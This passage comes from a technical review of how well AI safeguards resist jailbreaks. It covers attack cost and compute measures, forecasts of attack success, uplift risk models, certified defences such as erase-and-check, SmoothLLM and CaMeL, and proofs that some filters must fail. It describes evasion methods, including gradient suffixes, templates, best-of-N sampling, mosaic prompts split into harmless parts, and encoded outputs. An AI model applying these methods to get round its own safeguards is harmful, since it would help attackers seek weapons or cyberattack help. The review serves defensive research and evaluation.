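The study's biggest omission, which makes the estimate too high, is every method that adapts an attack to the target's responses. Running such a search for each combination would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 limit is therefore least reliable for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which it matters most. The universal jailbreak that AI Frontiers reported in GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with the study, but it shows how little the limit rules out.

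FAR.AI has used the same building blocks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give operational help with weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use in their products. Failing it is therefore good evidence that a developer neglected available defences, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is secure.

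The standard could also lose value as developers respond to it. FAR.AI shared the unredacted results with developers so they could fix the problems. A developer could train its classifiers on these building blocks and do much better in the next round without becoming much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help if the revisions include attacks that developers haven't seen.

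### Measuring the cost in computation

Testers often report how many harmful requests an attack gets a model to answer within a fixed number of queries. This treats all queries as equal, although some attacks use far more computation between queries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Passing a text of L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N × L operations. They add up the operations for every pass through the target, any model that helps write the attack, and an 8-billion-parameter model that judges whether each attempt worked.

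Each limit on the number of attack steps gives a value for risk and a value for compute. Risk is the share of requests that the attack breaks within that limit. Compute is the average number of operations the attack uses per request, given that it stops working on a request once it breaks it. Plotting risk against compute as the limit increases gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary figure is the compute at which risk first reaches 50%, or infinity if it never does.

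For example, suppose each step takes 10 units of compute, and an attack on four requests breaks the first after one step, the second after two and the third after four, but never breaks the fourth. After two steps, the attack has broken half the requests. The attacker has used 10 units on the first request and 20 on each of the others, or 70 in total. The compute to 50% risk is therefore 17.5 units per request.

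The researchers ran three kinds of attack on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. Each cell of the table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, followed by the share of requests broken within ten steps.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) | 20 times |
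| Rewriting by another AI model | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) | 2.5 times |
| Fixed templates | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) | 2.8 times |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is well protected against gradient attacks but almost as vulnerable as a small one to template attacks, which need little compute. The claim about templates is more convincing. A step of the gradient attack consists mainly of about 130 passes through the target, and each pass takes 14 times as much compute on the largest model because it has 14 times as many parameters. Most of the twentyfold increase in compute would therefore occur even if the larger model's safety training were no better. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is clearer evidence of resistance. The compute for a template attack grows more slowly partly because it includes the judging model, which uses about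 the same amount for any size of target.

An attacker would choose the working method that needs the least compute. On the largest model, the gradient attack needs over 17 times as much compute as the templates to succeed on half the requests, so making it need even more would do little to stop anyone who has the templates.

The curves can also show that a safeguard helps against one attack and hurts against another. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The extra training raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations for the rewriting attack, and from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion for the template attack. But the gradient attack succeeded on 67% of requests within ten steps against the version with extra training, compared with 36% against the original. The researchers think this is because the extra training used attacks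 in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings a gradient search produces.

The shape of a success curve is useful too. When the researchers developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used them on Qwen3-8B, success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. More compute of the same kind would probably have helped the attacker little. A curve still rising at 15% when the test ended would be much more worrying.

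These are small experiments. The largest target had 8 billion parameters, none of the models had separate classifiers in front of them, and no attack adapted to a particular defence. The limit of ten steps is especially restrictive for the gradient attack, which normally runs for 500. An "infinite" cost in this study means only that the attack had not broken half the requests after ten steps. Ten steps took about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor, so a real attacker could easily run many more.

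### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Testers who can't make 10,000 attempts on each request can make 100 and extrapolate from the results. This is simplest for best-of-N attacks, in which the attacker sends N randomly varied versions of a request and needs only one to work.

If every request were equally hard, the forecast would be easy. An attack that broke 10% of requests within ten attempts would break 65% within 100 (1 − 0.9^10). In practice, some requests fall almost immediately and others hold out for a long time, so the success rate rises more slowly. Researchers often describe the rise with a power law, in which S is the share of requests broken after N attempts and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

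−ln(S) = a × N^(−b)

Under this law, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −ln(S) by the same factor. Suppose a tester measures S at 10% after ten attempts and 30% after 100. Then −ln(S) has fallen from 2.30 to 1.20, and the tester can multiply by the same factor, 0.52, to estimate S after 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts per request | −ln(S) | Requests broken | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% | Measured |
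| 100 | 1.20 | 30% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 53% | Forecast |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 72% | Forecast |

A safeguard that seemed to stop 70% of requests would therefore stop only 28% against an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts. But small measurement errors can change this forecast considerably. If the true success rate after 100 attempts were 25% or 35%, the forecast for 10,000 attempts would be about 60% or 80%. With only two measurements, the tester also can't check whether a power law fits.

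*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the much larger number that a deployed model receives. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The paper forecasts these top probabilities using extreme-value distributions, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

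Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. A developer can calculate chances this small from the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the answer. If a power law of the same form holds, the exponent shrinks in size by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query's chance of failure then rises from 10^-9 for 100 queries to 10^-6 for 1,000, 10^-4 for 10,000, about 10^-2.7 for 100,000 and about 10^-1.8 for a million. So a developer testing 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but if a million users sent one query each, at least one of them would probably send a query that fails about once in 60 tries.

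Forecasting from test queries only works if later queries come from the same distribution. The paper examines changes in the number of queries, not in their type, and acknowledges that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. For ordinary accidents, a developer can sample past traffic and hope that future traffic looks similar. Deliberate misuse is much harder to forecast because attackers look for queries unlike the ones the developer tested.

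The FAR.AI data illustrate how large the error can be. A forecast based on random combinations would be about 56 tries to find a universal jailbreak in Gemini. The expert needed about two with the same building blocks. More random testing would not have corrected this error, because the forecast was accurate for random search.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* discusses two ways to reduce the problem. A developer can keep updating the forecast from real traffic after release to catch changes in that traffic. It can also search for the worst queries during testing, but it then has to assume that its search is at least as good as the attackers'. The paper suggests using both, because they depend on different assumptions.

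### From effort to expected harm

A developer can't tell from the cost of a break alone whether a safeguard is strong enough, even if the estimate is accurate. Clymer and colleagues define their novice attacker as having less than $30,000, so a novice with the right tools could be able to afford to break a safeguard at a cost of $14,200. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist, and how much harm they could do if they succeeded.

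Their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, tries to include all of these. It is built around what they call an uplift model, which starts with the expected harm per year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of succeeding after spending time t. The developer applies the formula to a world without the AI model and to one with the protected model. The difference between the two results is the risk the model adds.

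The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If the red team needed E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker gets the same help and the same chance of success, but later. The safeguards reduce risk because some people give up during the delay.

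An invented example shows how the calculation works. A novice with an unprotected model makes 3 requests a day and, after 300 requests, has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, compared with 0.1% for someone without AI. There are 50 attempts a year. The red team takes 200 days to get 300 requests past the safeguards, which lengthens the whole project from 100 days to 300. Experts believe that 20% of would-be attackers would persist for 100 days and 2% for 300. For simplicity, the example assumes that anyone who gives up early has the same 0.1% chance as someone without AI.

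| Situation | Attackers who get all 300 answers | Expected damage per year | Added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | $50 million | – |
| Unprotected model | 20% | $240 million | $190 million |
| Protected model | 2% | $69 million | $19 million |

The safeguards cut the added risk by 90%. But the 2% is an expert's guess about how persistent people would be, and such people may never have existed. If 10% would persist for 300 days, the added risk would be $95 million with the same red-team result. More red-teaming wouldn't help, because the number of hours needed to break the safeguard isn't the main source of uncertainty.

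Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose numbers that err toward overestimating risk. One assumption is that an AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Another is that attackers would send the same requests in the same order whether or not the AI model is protected. A developer that uses very cautious numbers may keep predicting disasters and restrict a useful AI model for no reason.

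In the model, durability can also change after release. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls almost to zero and the added risk in the example eventually returns to $190 million a year. The increase takes time because each attempt takes months. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, which used example numbers, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer that promised to repair the safeguard or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

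That margin depends on the harm requiring a long project. The authors leave open how to handle threats an attacker could carry out with a few requests in a few days, which could include some cyberattacks. The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts. This seems optimistic, because news of an easy method could attract people who would otherwise never try.

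The complete safety case combines the calculation with several claims about the testing. The requests must represent what attackers would ask, the red team must be more skilled than the novices it stands in for, and the developer must keep testing after release and respond on time. The developer supports many of these claims with expert judgement, which is weaker than measurement, but listing them separately lets outsiders see which one to dispute. Outsiders have much less to examine in a statement that testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

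### What a common standard would add

These methods need numbers that developers don't currently report in a comparable form. The UK AI Security Institute measures expert-hours, FAR.AI measures dollars, and Anthropic's bounties have used different questions and prizes. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for fixing this.

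The first two would have developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how capable the model is after a bypass, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. FAR.AI's leaderboard lacks the last two measures. When the researchers sent Fable 5 the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model could answer, but a safeguard that blocked all questions in the five domains, including harmless ones, would have done equally well. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate, though they cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models noticeably worse.

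GovAI also recommends a separate report for each major way of deploying a model. The same model may have strict classifiers in a chat app and weaker ones for approved business customers, and attackers will look for the weakest version they can reach. FAR.AI tested each model only through the developer's API and did not run any of them as agents on multi-step tasks.

GovAI also recommends that developers state in advance how much stronger their safeguards must become as their models become more useful for biology, and that they explain how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. In the uplift model, a more capable AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed, so a safeguard that still takes 200 days to evade would allow more risk. GovAI further suggests giving vetted scientists access to less restricted models, with extra oversight, so that developers could keep strict safeguards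 for everyone else while blocking less legitimate research.

Finally, the report sketches a way to combine the results into "safeguard levels" that indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. The Frontier Model Forum's scale grades one jailbreak at a time, while these levels would grade the whole deployment, including access controls and monitoring. GovAI describes this framework as preliminary. A single level would be easy for governments to use, but good results in some areas could hide a serious weakness in another, just as an average over Grok's five domains would have hidden the difference between biology and the other four. The levels would be more useful if developers also had to publish the measurements behind them.

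## Mathematical guarantees and where they stop

Unlike a cost estimate such as FAR.AI's, a certificate doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. But researchers can only prove guarantees for sets of attacks they can define precisely, and real attackers can use attacks outside those sets.

### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-sized photographs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. It draws the noise for each colour value separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

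Suppose f gives the noisy copies one label with probability pA and the runner-up label with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that g will give the same answer for every image closer than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

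The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much, whatever f is. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f for the defender splits the cloud with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With that f, a change of size d lowers the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. In the example, the share falls from 90% to 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64, where g could switch labels. Every other f does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the classifier. Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the worst f fails just beyond this radius.

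A developer can't calculate pA exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for a full-sized photograph and left a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 4σ. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show that more noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise.

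| Radius | Correct and certified to that radius | Correct when nobody is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small. In the re-tests of image defences, attackers could usually change each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values by 0.031, which adds up to a distance of about 1.74. The certificate in the example covers about a third of that.

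### Why rewordings are harder to bound

For images, distance is a reasonable measure of how much the meaning has changed. If no colour value in a picture of a truck changes much, a person still sees the same truck, so the label should stay the same. A proof about all nearby images therefore covers attacks that matter.

The distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence, while translating a request into French changes almost every word and keeps the meaning. To certify a filter against rewording, researchers would need a precise description of every text that makes the same harmful request, and no such description exists.

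Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that they don't care whether a person would notice the changes. They can add a string of gibberish longer than the request. Designers of text certificates therefore cover only changes up to a set limit on something countable, such as the number of added tokens. They can't test every possibility even within that limit, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 ways to add 20 of them.

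### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, covers all 10^90 possibilities with 21 checks. It uses an ordinary filter that labels text harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then deletes the last token and runs it again, repeating this until it has deleted a maximum of d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

Suppose an attacker adds 6 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and d is 20. After six deletions, the filter sees exactly the original request. If it recognises that request as harmful, the system blocks the prompt, whatever the 6 tokens were. For up to d added tokens, this gives

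detection rate under attack ≥ the filter's detection rate on plain requests

A developer can therefore measure the certified rate without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests using Llama 2 as the filter, and all of 120 requests using DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task. Without the deletions, a gradient attack that added 20 tokens got every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter.

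The guarantee holds only if the filter recognises the plain request. The filter caught all 120 test requests, but by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Those requests were also openly harmful, averaged about 15 tokens and came from the same collection as the training examples. A question that is dangerous only as part of a larger plan could easily get past the filter with nothing added, and the guarantee would then not apply. An attacker can also reword a request until the filter misses it. Kumar and colleagues leave guarantees against changes to the request itself to future work.

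The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a request of 16 tokens with 20 added, the number of versions to check is:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

With the small filter, covering just 6 scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions of a prompt with tokens deleted from the end. This caught over 90% of the gradient attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but it provides no guarantee.

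More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless fragment in 1,000, and the errors were independent, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 531 checks would block 41%. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the small filter on fragments of harmless prompts. In the one-block case, the filter wrongly blocked 2 of 120 harmless prompts, or 1.7%. Those prompts were simple questions written by ChatGPT, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify. Even 1.7% is over 30 times the share of real traffic that the final version of Anthropic's classifiers refused.

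### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses random noise to defend chatbots. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs every copy through the model. It then classifies each answer as harmful or not and returns one that agrees with the majority.

This defence works well against strings produced by gradient search, because they are fragile. On Vicuna, an open-weight model, such an attack succeeded 98% of the time without the defence and less than 1% of the time with it.

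The guarantee needs an assumption that Robey and colleagues call k-instability. It means that an attack always fails if at least k characters of its added string change, and always works if fewer change. Given k, they can calculate the chance α that the attack fails on a randomly altered copy. With N copies, the chance that the defence works is then

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

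where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it works only 37% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever outcome is more common.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every attack within the radius and holds for any classifier, whereas Robey and colleagues' guarantee relies on an assumption about the attack, which the attacker chooses. A jailbreak in ordinary sentences can survive many typing errors, since language models read misspelt text quite well. When another language model wrote the jailbreaks, SmoothLLM only halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive version of the gradient attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. But they designed both the attack and the defence,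 and they tuned the attack on a substitute because the real defence has no usable gradient.

The random changes also make the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that k-instability rarely holds in practice. As more characters change, an attack's success rate decays exponentially instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and calculates the defence's chance of success from that. The resulting estimate is more believable, but ε comes from measurements of existing attacks. A new attack designed to withstand character changes could have a much larger ε, so the estimate is more a forecast than a proof that covers all attackers.

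### Certified defences of 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete tokens at random instead of changing characters. They delete only from the part of the prompt an attacker could have altered and leave its fixed structure intact. Their certificate covers every prompt that differs from the original by up to a certain number of tokens.

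As a hypothetical example, suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens and each sample keeps a random 20 of them. If an attacker changes 2 tokens, about 36% of the samples will contain at least one changed token, and in the worst case the model answers all of those. So if the model refuses more than 86% of the samples of the original request, the majority vote will still be to refuse after the attack. With 3 changed tokens, it would have to refuse over 99% of the original samples. With 4, there is no guarantee even if it refuses all of them.

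Keeping only 5 tokens per sample would allow for 10 changes, but a model can hardly tell what a request is about from a twentieth of its text. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to recover the meaning of incomplete prompts. On Llama 3, they report that the success rate of gradient attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.

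The 1.2% is a measured attack success rate, so it is the same kind of evidence as any other test against known attacks. Only the limit on changed tokens comes from the proof. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also combines proof and measurement. It calls its defence guaranteed and reports that the defence works against adaptive attacks, on any model and without access to the parameters. Good results against particular adaptive attacks are useful, but they aren't part of the guarantee.

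### Guarantees from the design of the system

A developer can also get a guarantee by limiting what an AI assistant can do, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on recognising harmful text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which does this for prompt injection by separating control flow (which actions the assistant takes, and in what order) from the untrusted data those actions handle.

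Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to send some meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email. One language model receives only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the notes, opens the email, extracts the address and sends the notes there. A separate model, which can't use any tools, extracts the address from the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the files aren't deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model that read the instruction can't add one.

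The attacker could still put a false address in the email. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and an ordinary program checks these records against a set of rules before every action. The rules might let the assistant send the notes to people who already have access to them, but require the user's approval for anyone else.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point loss is small for a guarantee, and much smaller than the loss from PIGuard, the best detector in Nasr and colleagues' re-test, although the set-ups differed. The guarantee depends on somebody writing sensible rules, and on users reading the approval requests instead of clicking through them. It doesn't cover attacks that only change what the user reads,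 such as a hidden instruction to summarise an email falsely.

CaMeL doesn't stop misuse, because it trusts the user by design. If the user asks for help with a weapon, CaMeL turns that request into the program it runs, and rules about where data may go can't detect that the answer itself is harmful. A developer can apply the same principle in a more limited way by leaving out tools that a product doesn't need. A customer-service assistant that can't run code can't carry out a cyberattack, though it could still explain one.

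### Whether the guarantees held

Researchers have fooled certified image classifiers without contradicting the theorems. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that looks for changes that are large in distance but hard to see. It favours smooth changes that lighten or darken parts of a picture without altering its colours much. It also tries to make the classifier give the noisy copies the same wrong label, because strong agreement produces a large certified radius.

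One version of the attack found a mislabelled picture in every case where the smoothed classifier had given an answer. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for ordinary ones, so anyone who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy label would have trusted the altered pictures more. But on ImageNet with the same noise, the altered pictures averaged 0.38 and the ordinary ones 0.61.

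Ghiasi and colleagues say the certificates are "still technically correct". The theorem guarantees that every image within the radius gets the same label, whether or not that label is right. The attacker has moved the image out of the original's certified region and into another where the classifier consistently gives the wrong label. Certificates for language models could have the same gap. If a model answers a reworded request, it may also answer every slight variation of it.

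A certificate can even help an attacker. It rules out any successful change smaller than R, so the attacker can skip shorter distances. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information in an attack that finds the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median size of the change by more than 10%.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found failures inside the certified radius, where the theorems rule them out. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, adding 0.1 and 0.2 in standard 64-bit arithmetic gives slightly more than 0.3. If rounding makes a certified radius slightly too large, the proof may not cover a thin layer of images just inside it. Jin and colleagues moved images towards the nearest point where the label changes, then tried thousands of tiny variations close to the certified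 limit.

Rounding can also make an attacker's change look smaller than it is. The researchers therefore counted successes twice, once with the rounded size of the change and once with an upper bound on its true size.

| Certified system | Success rate, ordinary rounding | Success rate, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for handwritten digits (worst case) | 23.24% | 0.16% |
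| Neural network for handwritten digits, checked by a solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing on handwritten digits (worst case) | 21.11% | not tested |

The last column is the fairer test of a certificate, and its rates are much lower. Some of the errors were also only in the thirteenth decimal place. Errors that small make almost no practical difference to a defender, since an attacker who can reach the edge of the certified radius can usually go a little further.

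Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified radius isn't a reliable fix, because rounding errors can build up over many calculations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could still attack after reducing the radius by 0.1. Their solution is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain the true value. When they used the lower bound as the radius, their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero.

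Apart from failures caused by rounding, the image certificates held within their stated limits. This is a much better record than the heuristic defences have, which mostly failed under conditions their designers had chosen. The proof for erase-and-check is only a few lines long, so it is less likely to contain an unnoticed mistake like the one in OCB2's proof. SmoothLLM's formula is correct, but real attacks often don't meet its assumption.

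Guarantees for language models have been tested against attacks much less than those for image models, partly because attackers can easily avoid them. A developer could still use erase-and-check to block short gradient-generated strings added to requests that its filter already recognises as harmful. Attackers would then have to reword their requests or use longer additions, and many handwritten jailbreaks already do both.

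## Proofs that some safeguards cannot work

A certificate proves that every attack in some set must fail. Since 2023, several groups have instead proved that, under stated assumptions, at least one attack must succeed against certain kinds of safeguard. Vassilev's theorem about finite sets of guardrails is one example. Each of these theorems depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker that may not hold in practice, so they do not show that safeguards are pointless.

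### Behaviours that training makes rare

Refusal training makes harmful answers rare, but it probably never brings their probability to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that a long enough prompt can bring such a behaviour back. They start by splitting the model's probability distribution over texts into two components:

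P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved one before anyone types anything. The idea behind the split is that the model learned from many sources, some of which behave badly. A prompt s changes the weights, and the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component become

odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that the ill-behaved component is much more likely to produce therefore makes the whole model behave more like that component. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After six sentences, the odds of P₋ to P₊ are about even, and after eight they are 100 to 1. If training had made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

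In general, let β be a lower limit on how much each sentence adds, on average, to the natural logarithm of P₋(s) / P₊(s). In the example, β is ln 10, or about 2.3. The number of sentences that is enough is then

length = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The term ε is how far the model's average score may stay above the ill-behaved component's limit. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 7.6 sentences for the example.

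The same method covers some common countermeasures. If the developer puts an instruction to behave well before every prompt, the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the instruction. In a conversation, the model's refusals also add weight to the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to outweigh them too. Generating n answers and showing only the best one adds just ln(n)/β to the length of text the attacker needs. In the example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers would force the attacker to write three more sentences.

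Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2. They couldn't extract the model's real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and took their prompts from the copy. The ordinary chat model lost its good behaviour after a few sentences of prompting, roughly as the theory predicted. Their estimates were 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, which give a prompt length of one to seven sentences. But they tested for a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to produce than accurate technical help.

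Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that training may make a bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out. For example, if training raised ln(1/α) from 5 to 25 and β from 4 to 20, the main term in the formula would stay at 1.25 sentences.

The theorem assumes that a model contains an ill-behaved component that stays bad and recognisably different from the rest whatever the prompt, and nobody has shown that real models contain one for weapons questions. It also guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. A model can write in the style of a weapons manual without knowing the technical content, so a developer who kept that knowledge out of the training data could avoid the part of the result that matters most for misuse. The theorem also covers only the model itself, and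 a separate input classifier might easily flag the prompts it relies on, because they consist of text typical of the ill-behaved component.

Newer theorems about training do little to change this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best trade-off between a model's reward and its distance from the original model, and *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment. Both concern alignment in general rather than attacks.

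### Judging text by its meaning

A filter outside the model must instead decide what a text means or what a program would do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that no filter can do this perfectly.

The first proof uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. If a perfect filter could recognise every damaging program, it could also be used to find out whether any harmless program eventually finishes. Adding a damaging step to the end of the harmless program creates a new program that does damage only if the original finishes, so the filter's result for the new program would show whether the original does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

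Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A developer can block any program its filter can't assess, though this would also block some harmless ones. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which is still useful even though malware authors regularly evade it.

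The second argument holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any code the user specifies, and that the filter checks only the finished text. For any harmful text and any harmless one, some code turns the first into the second. If the filter must block every text that the recipient might decode into something harmful, it must block the harmless text too. The filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

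That requirement is extreme. By the same standard, a wartime censor would have to burn every letter, because any sentence could be a prearranged signal. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, so a filter that reads the request and the answer together, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, has information that the filter in the proof lacks. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, but reply that a request containing complicated instructions can be as hard to judge as a program, since the only general way to learn what a program does is to run it.

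### Harmful wholes made from harmless parts

Even a filter that classified every text correctly could miss a harmful task that a user had split into harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, contains code that encrypts files, but so does ordinary backup software. If a user requests each component in a separate conversation, every request and answer the filter checks is harmless.

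In the worst case, even a filter that permits only two answers leaks information. Each answer can carry one bit (a 0 or a 1), and enough bits can encode any text. But a 1,000-character answer, at 8 bits per character, would take 8,000 conversations. The attack also works only if the input filter lets through the unusual instructions it requires.

An attacker who uses mosaic prompts has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Anyone can get all 26 letters of the alphabet from a chatbot, but only someone who already knows a secret can use them to spell it out. This need for prior knowledge stops novices more than experts, and it is less of a barrier if the model will also explain how the parts fit together.

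Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring in addition to filters. A developer could also allow only a fixed list of approved requests and answers and check every combination in advance, but this would turn the model into a large lookup table.

### Measuring leaked information

If harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, a test that counts refusals misses part of the danger. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much an attacker learns. Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p_before before the conversation and p_after afterwards. The leakage is

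leakage = p_after · ln(p_after / p_before)

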